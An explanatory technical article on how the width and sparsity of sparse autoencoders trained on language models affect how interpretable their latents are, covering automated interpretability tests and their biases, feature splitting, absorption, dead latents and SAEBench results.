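Training every SAE on the same 500 million tokens, which gives each latent in a wide dictionary fewer firings to learn from, probably held the wide dictionaries back. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens a TopK SAE needs to converge grows roughly as the width to the power 0.6 on GPT-2 small, and 0.65 on GPT-4. If a similar rule holds for Gemma-2-2B, making a dictionary 16 times as wide means it needs

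$$16^{0.6} \approx 5.3 \quad\text{to}\quad 16^{0.65} \approx 6.1$$

times as many tokens.

The handicap may be small, though. Karvonen and colleagues tested their 16,000-latent TopK and ReLU SAEs at several points during training, and on many of their measures, most of the improvement came in the first 50 million tokens. At the same L0, the average latent in the 65,000-latent dictionary fires about as many times over 500 million tokens as one in the 16,000-latent dictionary does over 125 million, which is well past that point.

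Too little training should make wide dictionaries look worse. In the December 2024 results, automated scores rose throughout training on average. So undertraining can't explain why the wide dictionaries scored higher, and a longer run might have increased the difference.

The widest dictionaries also used about 16 times as much training compute as the narrowest, so the comparison doesn't show which would do better with equal compute.

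### What a higher average could mean

A 3-point rise in the average means the judge gets about 0.4 more sequences right per latent. If the rise came from about one latent in ten going from 71% to 100% while the rest stayed the same, the share of interpretable latents would rise by about 10 points for any pass mark between those scores. If it came from every latent becoming slightly easier to describe, the share might barely change.

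Sampling error is a smaller concern. If scores range from 0% to 100% and average 85%, their standard deviation across latents is at most 36 points, which would require every latent to score either 0% or 100%. The standard error of an average over 1,000 latents would then be 1.1 points. In practice it should be well below that, and a trend that appears in seven designs is unlikely to be due to chance.

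### Rare latents make the test easier

A more serious concern is that the test gets easier as dictionaries widen. At a fixed L0, the average latent fires on a share of tokens equal to L0 divided by the width, so latents in a wider dictionary fire less often.

In a narrow dictionary, a latent will often fire by chance somewhere in the test's ten random 21-token sequences, and these firings are frequently weak ones that the description doesn't cover. A latent in a wide dictionary almost never fires in the random sequences, so "no" is nearly always the right answer for them.

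The table shows how much this could matter at an L0 of 80, assuming that all latents fire equally often and independently. The last column is the score of a judge who ignores the description and always answers "no".

| Width | Tokens on which the average latent fires | Random sequences with a firing | Score for always answering "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 2.0% | 34% | 47% |
| 16,384 | 0.49% | 10% | 64% |
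| 65,536 | 0.12% | 2.5% | 70% |
| 1,048,576 | 0.008% | 0.2% | 71% |

A judge with no useful information would gain 23 points when the dictionary grows from 4,096 to 65,536 latents, regardless of how interpretable the latents are.

These figures overstate the problem. Some latents fire far more often than others, so the typical latent in the narrow dictionary fires less often than the average suggests. Firings also tend to cluster. A latent for legal language, for example, fires many times in one contract and not at all in most other texts. Both facts reduce the number of random sequences that contain a firing. The judge would also score 100% at any width if a description predicted every firing correctly, so the bias matters only to the extent that descriptions are imperfect, which they usually are.

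Limited training therefore biases the comparison against wide dictionaries, while an easier test biases it in their favor. The second bias could be larger between 4,000 and 16,000 latents, where the "no" score rises by 17 points even though both dictionaries are fairly small. I wouldn't put much weight on a rise over that range by itself.

### Up to 1 million latents

Karvonen and colleagues ran the same test on wider dictionaries from Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope (2024), a large public collection of JumpReLU SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. They scored SAEs with about 16,000, 65,000, 131,000 and 1 million latents on three layers of Gemma-2-2B and three of Gemma-2-9B, comparing widths at similar L0. Automated interpretability scores improved consistently with width on both models.

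Most of the bias from rare latents is already present at 65,000 latents. From 65,000 to 1 million, the score for always answering "no" rises by only about 1 point at an L0 of 80. If judges do noticeably better on the wider dictionaries in that range, fewer chance firings in the random text can't be the main reason.

But a different bias grows with width, because the test leaves out latents that fire too rarely. At an L0 of 80 and over 2 million tokens of test text, the average latent fires about 39,000 times in a dictionary of 4,096 latents, but only about 150 times in a dictionary of 1 million. The test will therefore leave out a larger share of the wider dictionary.

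The Gemma Scope scores also can't be used directly to extend the curve for the smaller SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues warn that the two collections differ in training data, number of training tokens and text length, and that the Gemma Scope SAEs trained for much longer. Two SAEs with 65,000 latents, one from each collection, may therefore score differently despite their equal width. The direction of the trend within each collection can still be compared.

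Quality can improve with width on one measure and decline on another. Karvonen and colleagues found that, on both collections, feature absorption got worse with width in most designs, even as the automated scores went up.

### Descriptions that are too broad

Another weakness of random text as a test of rare latents is that it seldom contains near misses. Gao and colleagues describe a latent that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "the word 'stop'" gets a high automated score, although the latent does not fire on most uses of the word.

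Suppose "stop" appears once in every 10,000 tokens, and one in twenty of those appearances follows "don't" or "can't". The ten random sequences together contain 210 tokens, so the chance that "stop" appears in any of them is only about 2%. A judge who relies on the bad description will therefore usually get all 14 sequences right. But in a large collection of text, the latent would be inactive for 19 out of 20 appearances of "stop".

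An equally bad description of a common latent is much easier to catch. If a latent fires only on commas in lists and the description is "commas", many random sequences will contain other commas, and the judge will misclassify them. The test therefore penalises overly broad descriptions mainly when the latent is common. As a dictionary widens and its latents become rarer and more specific, scores could rise even if the descriptions were no more accurate.

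Gao and colleagues expect this problem to get worse as SAEs grow, so they wanted a test that also counts false alarms, where a description predicts that a latent will fire but it doesn't. Using GPT-4 as the judge would have been extremely expensive, because finding rare false alarms requires a lot of text.

### Explaining latents with text patterns

Their cheaper alternative was an improved version of Neuron to Graph (N2G), a method that describes a latent with short sequences of tokens instead of English. It works as follows:

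1. Take up to 16 random examples on which the latent fires.
2. Shorten each one from the left, keeping the shortest ending that still activates the latent at half its original strength or more.
3. Replace each remaining token with a blank. If the latent still fires, that position becomes a wildcard, which any token can fill.
4. Add a blank at the start to check whether the latent depends on the position of the text.
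5. Combine the resulting patterns into one explanation.

For the latent in the example, the method would start with something like "she told him they can't stop" and cut it down to "can't stop". It would keep "can't" in the pattern because replacing that word with a blank would switch the latent off. A different example would add "don't stop".

Gao and colleagues then measured precision, the share of predicted firings that are real, and recall, the share of real firings that the patterns predict. They measured recall on another 16 random firings that they hadn't used to build the patterns.

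Under the assumptions above, the explanation "stop" would have a recall of 100% but a precision of 5%, while "don't stop" and "can't stop" together would have 100% precision and recall. Real explanations vary widely. Of two that the researchers show, one has a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, and the other has a precision of 0.06 and a recall of 0.05.

On GPT-2 small, latents were generally easiest to explain with N2G in SAEs with more latents and fewer active at once. This supports the SAEBench trend. Because N2G loses precision when a pattern is too broad, the result also suggests that wide dictionaries score better for reasons other than judges overlooking false alarms.

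One exception was an SAE with 2,048 latents and 512 active per token, whose latents were also easy to explain on average. Its average latent fires on a quarter of all tokens, so predicting that it always fires gives a recall of 100% and a precision of 25%. The same guess for a latent that fires on one token in a thousand would have a precision of 0.1%. The small SAE's high scores come from this kind of guess, so they don't show that its latents are meaningful.

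N2G's main limitation is that it can only find very simple patterns. A latent for sarcasm, or for code with a security flaw, would score badly even if a person could easily understand it. If widening a dictionary produces more latents for particular words and phrases, N2G scores will rise even if the share of latents that people can understand stays the same. The SAEs also processed only 64 tokens of text at a time, which Gao and colleagues think may be too short for the most interesting behaviour to appear.

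### How much of the model do the explanations recover?

An average over latents gives the same weight to a latent that fires once in a million tokens as to one that fires in every sentence. Gao and colleagues also ran a test that gives more weight to latents the model uses more. They replaced each latent's real activation with the one its N2G explanation predicts, rebuilt the activation vector from these predictions, and put the result into GPT-2 small to measure how well the model then predicted text.

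The explanation gives a simulated activation $s$ for each token, which may be too large or too small overall compared with the real activation $a$. The researchers multiply it by a constant,

$$c = \frac{\mathbb{E}[sa]}{\mathbb{E}[s^2]}$$

which is the value that minimises the average squared difference between $cs$ and $a$. A latent with a useless explanation then contributes very little, because $s$ and $a$ are rarely large on the same token.

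GPT-2 small predicted text better with explanations from wider and sparser SAEs. The best explanations also recovered more of the model's performance than *bigram* predictions, which use only the previous token.

It's hard to say how much of the gain from width comes from better explanations. Wider SAEs reconstruct activations more accurately, so explanations of the same quality could produce better predictions. The gain from sparsity is easier to interpret because fewer active latents make the reconstruction worse, so the explanations must have improved enough to make up for it.

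### Tests of known concepts and of effects

Two other measures from the same study also generally improved with width, but they say less about a random latent.

In one test, Gao and colleagues used 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as identifying sentiment or language. They trained a simple classifier on each latent separately, kept the best latent for each task and averaged the results. Wider SAEs generally did better. But the best of 65,000 latents will tend to beat the best of 4,000 even if the typical latent is no better, because there are more to choose from. The test shows whether an SAE contains a latent for a given concept, but the other latents could all be meaningless.

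A similar test in SAEBench showed no clear benefit from width. Karvonen and colleagues choose latents by how much their average activation differs between positive and negative examples, and report that scores fell within a narrow range across widths, designs and levels of sparsity. In the December 2024 results, wider dictionaries scored lower in an early layer of Gemma-2-2B, and results in later layers were mixed.

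The other measure concerns what a latent does to the model's output. Gao and colleagues switched off the active latents on a token one at a time and recorded how the model's scores for every possible next token changed, at that position and later ones, over 16 tokens in total. They summarised the changes $v$ with

$$\left(\frac{\lVert v \rVert_1}{\lVert v \rVert_2}\right)^2$$

which is roughly the number of scores that changed. If ten of them change by the same amount and the rest don't change at all, the formula gives exactly ten. As a share of all the scores, latents came out at 10% to 14%, compared with about 60% for single entries of the activation vector. Wider SAEs generally had latents with more concentrated effects.

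A latent that changes a few predictions is probably easier to understand than one that changes thousands. But a latent's effect can be limited to a few predictions and still make no sense, and a latent for a broad concept such as "this text is in French" should change many.

### Dictionaries with millions of latents

None of those explanation scores are for the 16-million-latent dictionary on GPT-4. Gao and colleagues write that a large fraction of the random activations they find in their SAEs, especially those on GPT-4, are "not yet adequately monosemantic", meaning that they don't clearly belong to a single concept. They hope that better methods, more latents and more training will fix this.

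This is consistent with the trend on smaller models. GPT-4 presumably represents many more concepts than GPT-2 small, and Gao and colleagues found that larger language models need wider dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error at a fixed number of active latents. A dictionary of 16 million latents could still be narrow for GPT-4. Its latents might be less interpretable than those in a much smaller dictionary on a much smaller model, even if widening either dictionary would make its latents more interpretable.

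For the same reason, extrapolating from the SAEBench results to a figure for a frontier model would be a mistake. The effect of width is visible only when width varies within one model.

Templeton and colleagues could have compared random samples across dictionary sizes, since they had dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents for Claude 3 Sonnet. In all three, fewer than 300 latents were active on the average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance. But the random-sample test they describe compares the interpretability of latents with that of neurons, rather than comparing dictionaries of different sizes.

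Claude 3 Opus wrote an explanation for each of 100 random latents and 100 random neurons, then used it to predict activations on text it hadn't seen when writing the explanation. By this measure, the latents were significantly more interpretable on average than the neurons. On a specificity rubric, the activations of random latents also matched their descriptions significantly better than the activations of neurons in the previous layer matched theirs. In a manual review of 50 latents and 50 neurons, the neurons typically fired in several unrelated contexts.

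Templeton and colleagues tested whether the latents were just copies of individual neurons by comparing a random subset of latents from the 1-million-latent dictionary with every neuron in the earlier layers. For 82% of the sampled latents, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3.

These are good reasons to prefer latents to neurons in that model, but they aren't evidence about width, because the text doesn't give separate results for the three dictionaries. Karvonen and colleagues also found that Gemma Scope latents scored significantly higher than neurons.

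Templeton and colleagues trained the larger dictionaries to achieve a lower training loss. They report that dictionaries with a low loss tend to have interpretable latents, and they call the loss a useful but imperfect proxy for quality. It is therefore plausible that the latents in the 34-million-latent dictionary are at least as clear as those in the smallest one, but this evidence is indirect.

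### Widening a dictionary without making its latents rarer

Cao and colleagues compared two designs meant to organise latents from general to specific. In their Tree SAE, some latents can fire only when a more general "parent" latent fires. In a Matryoshka SAE, smaller groups of latents are nested inside larger ones, and each group has to reconstruct the activation by itself.

They trained both on GPT-2 small with 6,144, 24,576 and 49,152 latents, and raised L0 in proportion, from 8 to 32 to 64, so the average latent fires on about 0.13% of tokens at every width. All the SAEs trained on 500 million tokens, so the average latent fires about 650,000 times during training. This removes both the shortage of training examples in wide dictionaries and most of the advantage they get from having rarer latents.

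The Tree SAE had the higher automated score at 6,144 latents. At the larger sizes the two designs scored about the same, except that the four-level Tree SAE did slightly worse at 49,152. Cao and colleagues focused mainly on the gap between the designs and don't report a general improvement with width like the one in SAEBench.

With this fix, L0 was eight times as high in the widest dictionary as in the narrowest. A higher L0 tends to lower automated scores, so the difference could have hidden a real benefit from width.

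Comparing the SAEs that Karvonen and colleagues trained could help separate these effects. Their widths increase by factors of four and their L0 targets by factors of two. The average latent fires on about 0.49% of tokens in a dictionary of 4,096 latents with an L0 of 20, one of 16,384 with an L0 of 80, and one of 65,536 with an L0 of 320. If the wider dictionaries still scored higher, rarer latents couldn't be the explanation, and the result would be more impressive given their higher L0. If they scored the same or lower, the test would be inconclusive, since harm from the higher L0 could be offsetting a benefit from width.

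## What widening a dictionary does to its latents

The extra latents in a wider dictionary could represent rarer concepts, narrower versions of concepts the smaller dictionary already covers, or combinations of those concepts. Some may never fire. These changes can raise or lower the share of interpretable latents, and some can raise it without making the SAE easier to understand.

### Rarer concepts

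Templeton and colleagues measured how common a concept has to be before it gets its own latent in each of their three Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries. They took 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables), keeping to ones that a single unambiguous word can name. They searched for matching latents as follows:

1. Give Claude a phrase ending in the concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and find the five latents most active on the last token.
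2. Have Claude describe what each of those latents fires on.
3. Have a person check whether any description specifically picks out the concept.

They then compared the results with how often each word appears in text similar to the SAEs' training data. Common concepts almost always had a latent, and very rare ones usually didn't. In all three dictionaries, the frequency at which a concept became more than 50% likely to have its own latent was slightly below

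$$\frac{1}{\text{number of alive latents}}$$

The smallest dictionary has about 1.03 million alive latents, so its threshold is slightly rarer than one appearance per million tokens. The largest has about 12 million, so its threshold is slightly rarer than one per 12 million. A concept that appears once in 5 million tokens therefore probably has its own latent in the largest dictionary but probably not in the smallest. Templeton and colleagues would expect to need about a billion alive latents for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

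Even the largest dictionary is far from complete. Claude can list all the London boroughs, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of them. The SAE can still represent a concept that has no latent of its own by combining broader latents. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" are enough to specify New York City.

Latents for rare concepts probably raise the share of interpretable latents, since a latent for one city or one element is easy to describe. But this experiment is weak evidence for that. Templeton and colleagues chose concepts with one-word names and then looked for matching latents, so they would have found clear latents even if most of the others were meaningless. They tested at most 800 concepts, and the largest dictionary has about 11 million more alive latents than the smallest.

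Rarity could also lower the rate by leaving latents with too few examples to learn from. If each latent needs a fixed number of examples, the training text has to grow in proportion to the number of latents. Gao and colleagues measured slower growth, which on GPT-4 would leave each latent in a dictionary 16 times as wide with about 38% as many examples. They note that this slower growth can't continue forever, because the number of examples per latent would approach zero.

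### One latent becomes eleven

In feature splitting, several more specific latents in a larger dictionary replace one latent in a smaller one. Templeton and colleagues found one "San Francisco" latent in their smallest dictionary, which split into two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. Bussmann and Leask's *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* describes a weekday latent in a GPT-2 small dictionary of 768 latents. A dictionary of 49,152 latents has separate ones for Monday, Tuesday and so on, and their average direction is close to that of the original weekday latent.

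Narrow latents tend to be easier to describe. One word is enough to describe a latent that fires only on Alcatraz. A broader San Francisco latent might fire on bridges, neighborhoods, street names and local companies, so a short description will either miss some of these or be vague.

Splitting can therefore raise the rate a lot without adding new subject matter. Suppose a dictionary has 100 alive latents, of which 60 are interpretable. If each of the 60 splits into eleven interpretable latents and the other 40 stay as they are, the rate rises from 60% to 660/700, or 94%. Yet someone reading the SAE's output would notice little improvement. A mention of San Francisco would still activate one interpretable latent, though a slightly more specific one, and the 40 uninterpretable latents would fire as often as before.

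The judge could also give all eleven latents the same description, such as "references to San Francisco", and they could all still do well on a detection test because random text rarely mentions the city. Anthropic's sort test would be more likely to catch this if it drew its latents from the same cluster.

Some new latents do not come from splitting, however. Templeton and colleagues also found a group of earthquake latents in the two larger dictionaries that has no counterpart in the smallest.

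### New latents or finer copies?

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, developed a way to separate new latents from finer copies, which they call stitching. They compare each latent's direction $d_i$ in the larger dictionary with every direction $d'_j$ in the smaller one, and record the closest match:

$$\max_j \frac{d_i \cdot d'_j}{\lVert d_i \rVert\, \lVert d'_j \rVert}$$

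This is the highest *cosine similarity*, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They call a latent "novel" if this value is below a cut-off and a "reconstruction" latent otherwise.

The labels were tested by adding each latent to the smaller SAE and measuring the change in reconstruction error. A latent with new information should reduce the error, while a copy should increase it because the SAE then adds the same information twice.

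They tried this on eight SAEs for GPT-2 small, with widths from 768 to 98,304. Bussmann and Leask, who first posted the method online, give the full results for adding each latent from the 1,536-latent SAE to the 768-latent one, with a cut-off of 0.7:

| Closest match in the smaller SAE | Latents that reduce the error | Latents that increase it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 or lower (novel) | 628 | 29 |
| Above 0.7 (reconstruction) | 281 | 598 |

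By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents, or 43%, are novel. Nearly all of these reduce the error, but so do about a third of the latents classed as copies, so the rule doesn't separate the two groups cleanly. Bussmann and Leask call the choice of 0.7 somewhat arbitrary. For two Gemma Scope SAEs, Leask and colleagues used 0.4 instead, so a latent with a closest match of 0.5 would be novel in one model and a copy in the other. The shares of novel latents in the two models therefore aren't comparable.

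One of the novel latents fires on "make sure". The latent with the nearest direction in the smaller SAE is for words like "suggest" and "note", and the similarity is only 0.35. When the "make sure" latent fires, error rises by 0.589 in the smaller SAE and 0.293 in the larger one, so the smaller SAE seems to be missing something the larger one captures.

Adding all 657 novel latents cuts the smaller SAE's error by almost 10%. The larger SAE's error is 18% lower than the smaller one's, so new information accounts for roughly half of the improvement. Replacing latents with the finer copies that resemble them almost always lowers L0, which fits the idea that splitting mainly makes the SAE sparser.

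Some latents would look new even at the same width, because training starts from random weights. Leask and colleagues compared pairs of GPT-2 SAEs of equal width and found that 94% of latents had a match above 0.7, so chance can explain only a small part of the 43%.

Chance could matter much more in wide dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights, and found that only 30% of latents were shared. A latent that appears only in a wider dictionary may therefore be due to different starting weights, not the extra width.

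Stitching also doesn't test whether latents are interpretable. It shows that a wider dictionary contains both latents that add new information and finer versions of latents in the smaller dictionary, but either group could have the higher share of interpretable latents.

### Combinations of concepts

Some of the latents that Leask and colleagues labeled as copies resemble several latents in the smaller SAE and may be combinations of them. Suppose a model represents three colors and three shapes. A small dictionary could have six latents, one for each color and one for each shape, and represent a blue square with two of them. A larger dictionary could have nine, one for each pairing of color and shape, and represent the blue square with a single latent.

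The sparsity penalty is lower for the nine-latent dictionary, which has one latent per color-shape pair. If "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions of length 1, each present at strength 1, the six-latent dictionary has an L1 penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. A single latent of length 1 pointing along their sum needs a strength of only $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, for the same perfect reconstruction, which cuts the penalty by 29% and halves the number of active latents. With ten colors and ten shapes, the pairs would take 100 latents instead of 20, so only a wide dictionary has room for many combinations.

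A latent that combines a color and a shape can pass an interpretability test, because "blue squares" is a good description. But the model may handle color and shape separately. In that case, nine interpretable latents, one for each combination of three colors and three shapes, represent only six concepts.

To look for combinations in a real model, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a *meta-SAE*, on the decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE has 2,304 units and rebuilds each direction from about four of them. The direction for Albert Einstein, for example, breaks down into units for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of the units that make up a latent and asked which of five latents they belonged to. It was right 73% of the time, compared with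 20% for guessing.

The meta-SAE's units also resemble the latents of ordinary SAEs of a similar size, which suggests that a wide dictionary consists partly of combinations of latents found in a narrow one. But the meta-SAE explains only 55% of the variance in the latents' directions, which leaves much of each latent unexplained. A latent for Einstein also seems useful even if "German", "famous" and "scientist" together would capture most of its meaning.

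*MetaSAEs* (Levinson, 2026) tried to prevent blended latents by training a meta-SAE alongside the main SAE and penalizing the main SAE for directions that the meta-SAE could easily rebuild. On GPT-2 large, with 20,480 latents and an L0 of 64 in both cases, the penalty raised the average fuzzing score from 0.230 to 0.248, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Only 51.6% of latents scored higher than their closest counterparts in an SAE trained without the penalty.

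Levinson's examples show that a narrower latent can be harder to describe. Without the penalty, a single latent fires on the word "too" and scores 0.727. With it, one latent fires on "too" as in "too hot" and scores 0.681, and another fires on "too" as in "me too" and scores only 0.174. A latent for "let" that scores 0.641 becomes three latents scoring 0.646, 0.497 and 0.273. "The word 'too'" is a simple description that works well for the original latent, but the judge has to understand how the word is used to tell the two new ones apart. These examples show that splitting doesn't always raise scores, though they may not be typical, because Levinson picked them to illustrate clean separation of meanings.

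### The "starts with S" latent that misses "short"

A different problem arises when one concept always implies another. The word "short" starts with S, so a latent for "short" and a latent for "starts with S" would both fire on it. But *A is for Absorption* (2024) reports that the main "starts with S" latent fires on other tokens that begin with S and not on "short", where a latent for "short" fires instead, even though the language model can spell the word.

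The researchers also trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that finds the direction in the model's activations that best predicts whether a token starts with S. The "short" latent has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with this direction, so it carries a small amount of the "starts with S" information, and the general latent is redundant on this word.

As with the blue square, one latent can fire in place of two with no loss of accuracy, so the training loss falls. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) therefore treats absorption as a form of splitting. Both replace overlapping concepts with latents that never fire together, and the general latent ends up representing "starts with S, but isn't one of the words that have their own latent".

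*When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) gives a worked example with ten words that start with S. One specific latent takes over "short" and "small", and another takes over "sound". The main latent fires on the other seven, so absorption is 30%. It has perfect specificity, because everything it fires on starts with S, but its sensitivity is only 70%.

Karvonen and colleagues use a version of this measure that also counts partial absorption. For each word, they add up how much the active latents contribute along the probe's direction, and calculate

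$$\text{absorption} = \frac{\text{contribution of other latents}}{\text{contribution of other latents} + \text{contribution of main latents}}$$

If the main latent contributes 3 units and a more specific one contributes 1, the score for that word is 0.25. If the main latent is inactive, the score is 1. Words that show no absorption score 0, and the final score is the average over all words the probe classifies correctly. A letter can have more than one main latent, so splitting its feature into a few broad latents doesn't count as absorption.

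Absorption has little effect on tests that use only text on which a latent fires. Claude's specificity grades for the S latent would be excellent, since all the text it fires on contains words starting with S. SAEBench's automated test could detect the absorption only if "short" appeared in a random sequence with no other S word that activates the latent. The latent for "short" is also very easy to describe. So absorption can get worse while automated scores improve, and detecting it would require a test of sensitivity.

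### Why absorption grows with width

Karvonen and colleagues found that as they widened their dictionaries from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, absorption got worse in every design, though only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs. Shi and colleagues cite experiments in which absorption rises with both width and sparsity, reaching average rates of up to about 0.35.

Karvonen and colleagues suspect that splitting is responsible. A narrow dictionary has no room for a separate "short" latent, so the general "starts with S" latent has to cover that word. A wide dictionary has room for latents for "short", "small", "sound" and thousands of other words, each of which can replace the general latent on its own word. This would also explain why Matryoshka SAEs are an exception. The smallest of their nested groups has to reconstruct the input on its own, so its general latents have to cover these cases even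 when the larger groups contain more specific latents.

Undertraining of the wider SAEs may also be a cause, but it can't be the only one, because the Matryoshka SAEs had the same amount of training and barely got worse.

Wider dictionaries also did worse on a related test in SAEBench, which removes an unwanted concept from a classifier, such as gender from a classifier for professions, by switching off a fixed number of latents. To check whether this was only because a fixed number is a smaller fraction of a wide dictionary, Karvonen and colleagues repeated the test with different numbers of latents. Wide dictionaries still did worse in designs other than Matryoshka, which makes it more likely that splitting or absorption had spread the concept over more latents. Leask and colleagues found a similar but uneven decline with width on GPT-2 small, using a test of whether switching off the latents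 for one concept leaves others intact.

*HiPACE* (2026) offers a competing account. An SAE can either represent a family of concepts with one shared direction or keep what is specific to each member, and absorption occurs when sharing gives a lower loss. In the paper's main example, a direction for "fruit" replaces separate latents for apples, bananas and pears. This is almost the reverse of the S case, where specific latents take over from the general one. Extra width would presumably reduce the fruit problem by making room for the separate latents, so this account doesn't naturally explain the SAEBench trend.

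The theory behind absorption also has gaps. Shi and colleagues point out that one derivation covers only a simplified two-latent dictionary with no biases and perpendicular concepts of equal strength. The derivation doesn't prove that the best possible dictionary would have absorption. They also describe a case where a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents has a lower combined reconstruction error and sparsity penalty than the best dictionary of two. So a lower loss in a wide dictionary doesn't by itself show that its latents are meaningful.

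### Why latents die

Latents learn only from tokens on which they fire. A ReLU turns a negative pre-activation into zero, and a tiny change to the latent's weights leaves it at zero, so that token gives no signal about how to improve the latent. The same is true of any latent outside the top *k* in a TopK SAE. If a latent's weights drift until it no longer fires on any text, it will usually stay dead.

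Wide dictionaries are especially prone to dead latents because, at a given L0, their latents fire on fewer tokens. *Update on how we train SAEs* (Conerly, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) reports that Anthropic's 2023 training method often produced many dead latents, or many nearly identical ones, at large widths. Near-duplicates can also distort the interpretable-latent rate, since ten copies of a clear latent would count as ten successes.

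Two remedies became common in 2024. The first is to initialize each latent's encoder weights in the same direction as its decoder weights. The latent then fires on activations that point along its decoder direction, where adding that direction is most likely to reduce the error. If the encoder and decoder directions were unrelated, the latent would often fire where it increased the error, and training would push its activation down.

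The second remedy, which Gao and colleagues introduced for TopK SAEs, is an extra loss called *AuxK*:

1. Calculate the error $e = x - \hat{x}$ that the SAE's normal reconstruction leaves behind.
2. Take the dead latents with the highest pre-activations, usually 512 of them, and use them to produce an estimate $\hat{e}$ of that error.
3. Add $\lVert e - \hat{e} \rVert^2$ to the loss with a small weight, usually 1/32.

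This gives dead latents a training signal even though they don't contribute to the normal reconstruction. Some learn to represent what the SAE is missing and start to fire again.

Gao and colleagues used both remedies to reduce the share of dead latents to 7% in their largest SAE. Anthropic relied on better initialization and other changes to training, without AuxK. In April 2024, Conerly and colleagues reported that fewer than 1% of latents were dead at the end of training, but warned that initial reconstruction error increases with width, which might cause problems in very large dictionaries. A month later, Templeton and colleagues reported using the same general method on Claude 3 Sonnet, where 65% of the latents in their largest dictionary were dead. This suggests that initialization isn't enough at that scale, although Anthropic's SAEs also differ from those of Gao and colleagues in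 their encoders, training data and underlying models.

Some of those latents may have been rarely active rather than dead. The threshold frequency for a concept in the largest dictionary is about once per 12 million tokens. A latent that fires at that rate on average has about a 43% chance of not firing in the 10 million tokens that Templeton and colleagues checked. The true chance is probably lower, because most latents also fire on text related to their main concept. Still, as dictionaries get wider and their concepts get rarer, a fixed cut-off will misclassify more working latents as dead.

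Dead latents lower the interpretable share of the whole dictionary. Reviving them raises the share among alive latents only if the revived latents are interpretable more often than the latents already alive. It isn't obvious that this holds for AuxK, which trains dead latents on the reconstruction error left by the rest of the SAE.

In *Rational Sparse Autoencoder*, Yin, Townsend and colleagues (2026) describe dead latents as a persistent problem for ReLU SAEs and note that TopK SAEs need extra losses to revive them. They took trained ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK SAEs, replaced the fixed rule that switches latents on with an adjustable ratio of two polynomials, and trained them a little further at the same L0. This adds only 20 numbers to each SAE and takes at most about 25 minutes on one consumer graphics card. Reconstruction improved, and the share of alive latents rose in almost all settings.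 Single concepts were also as easy to detect from the latents as before, but that test doesn't measure whether a randomly chosen revived latent is interpretable.

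## How the number of active latents affects interpretability

Sparser SAEs tend to get higher automated interpretability scores. Denser SAEs do better on several other tests, and experiments on artificial data suggest that having too few active latents per input (a low L0) makes latents blend separate concepts. These findings are compatible because a latent can be easy to describe even if its direction doesn't accurately represent the concept.

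### Fewer weak activations and narrower firing

Lowering L0 removes weak activations. In a TopK SAE, cutting *k* from 64 to 32 switches off the weaker half of the active latents on every token. Paulo and Belrose found in an odd-one-out test that people have more trouble interpreting weak activations, so removing them could raise a latent's score even if its direction stayed the same. Gao and colleagues list this removal as a benefit of TopK, because a random example of a latent firing is more likely to fit its main concept once the weak activations are gone.

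At a lower L0, the average latent also fires on fewer tokens. In a dictionary of 65,536 latents, it fires on about 1 token in 100 at an L0 of 640, but only 1 in 3,300 at an L0 of 20. A latent that fires less often can represent something much narrower, so a short phrase is more likely to describe everything it fires on.

A reader can learn more about a token from an SAE with a lower share of interpretable latents. Suppose 90% of the active latents are interpretable at an L0 of 20, and 70% at an L0 of 100. The sparser SAE then has 18 interpretable latents and 2 uninterpretable ones per token, while the denser one has 70 and 30. The denser SAE's latents take longer to read and more of them are unexplained, but they also provide more usable information.

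### One active latent per token

The extreme case is an L0 of 1, where a single latent has to represent everything about a token. Suppose the activation vector records ten independent yes-or-no properties, such as whether the text is in French and whether it is a question. Ten latents could represent these if any number could fire together. With only one active latent, the SAE needs a separate latent for every combination, or 1,023 latents, excluding the case where no property is present.

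Each of these latents might have a good description, such as "a question in French about money", so the share of interpretable latents could be very high. But 512 different latents would involve French, and none of them would show that the model represents French as a single property. This is why the infinitely wide SAE that Karvonen et al. and Gao et al. describe would explain nothing, despite its perfect reconstruction.

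Real SAEs are nowhere near this limit. The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to their GPT-4 SAEs covers 32 to 512 active latents. Extending it down to one gives an error of about 0.72 for a dictionary of 17 million latents, which is far from perfect, though the formula may be quite inaccurate so far outside its range. The thought experiment is still relevant because pressure towards a low L0 favors latents for combinations, like the one for blue squares.

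### SAEBench from an L0 of 20 to 1,000

Karvonen and colleagues tested SAEs with an L0 between 20 and about 1,000, a much wider range than the usual 20 to 200. Different tests favored different levels of sparsity:

| Test | What a good score requires | Where scores tend to be best |
|---|---|---|
| Automated interpretability | A judge can predict from a description where the latent fires | Low L0 |
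| Loss recovered | The model still predicts text well using the reconstruction | High L0 |
| Absorption | General latents fire on all their cases | High L0 |
| RAVEL | Changing one fact about something leaves its other facts alone | High L0, above 400 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Removing the latents for one category harms only the classifier for that category | High L0, above 400 |
| Spurious correlation removal | Removing a few latents removes an unwanted concept from a classifier | Usually 20 to 200 |
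| Sparse probing | A single latent identifies a known concept | Often moderate, but varies by layer |

The RAVEL test shows how a denser SAE can be more useful. Researchers try to make the language model treat Paris as a city in Japan while still treating French as the language people speak there. This works only if the SAE represents country and language separately. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that very sparse SAEs pack several concepts into each active latent, which would make it hard to change one concept alone.

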